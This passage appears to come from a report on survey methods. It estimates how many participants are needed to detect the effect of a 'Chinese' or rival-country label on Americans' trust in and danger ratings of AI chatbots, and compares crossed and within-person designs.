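A Chinese label lowered Americans' human-like trust in AI by 0.26 standard deviations, which is the best guide to the size of a country label's effect. Nobody has measured the effect on danger ratings, which could be larger or smaller. The invented figures in the example probably overstate it. If danger ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations would be 6.5 points, about half of the 12.5 in the example.

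To compare two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With d = 0.26, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0676, or about 230 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

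At this stage, the crossed design needs only about 460 people, 230 who read "own country" and 230 who read "rival country". Researchers can use the same people to measure the effect of the record. They should recruit more than 460, since some people will forget the label, as some did in the American chatbot experiment.

Finding out whether test results reduce the label's effect takes far more people than detecting the effect itself, because researchers must compare two differences, each with its own error. If the test results removed the effect completely, the study would need about 1,860 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they halved it, the study would need about 7,400. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 or 2,000 people can therefore detect a label effect of this size, but will often be too small to show why it occurs.

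Having each person rate both countries' chatbots requires far fewer participants. If a person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 116 people are enough to detect the basic label effect, because each person serves as their own comparison. But people who see the same chatbot under two flags will easily guess what the study is about, and some will give equal ratings to avoid looking prejudiced. Researchers could analyse the first ratings separately to see how much answers change once people know about the comparison.
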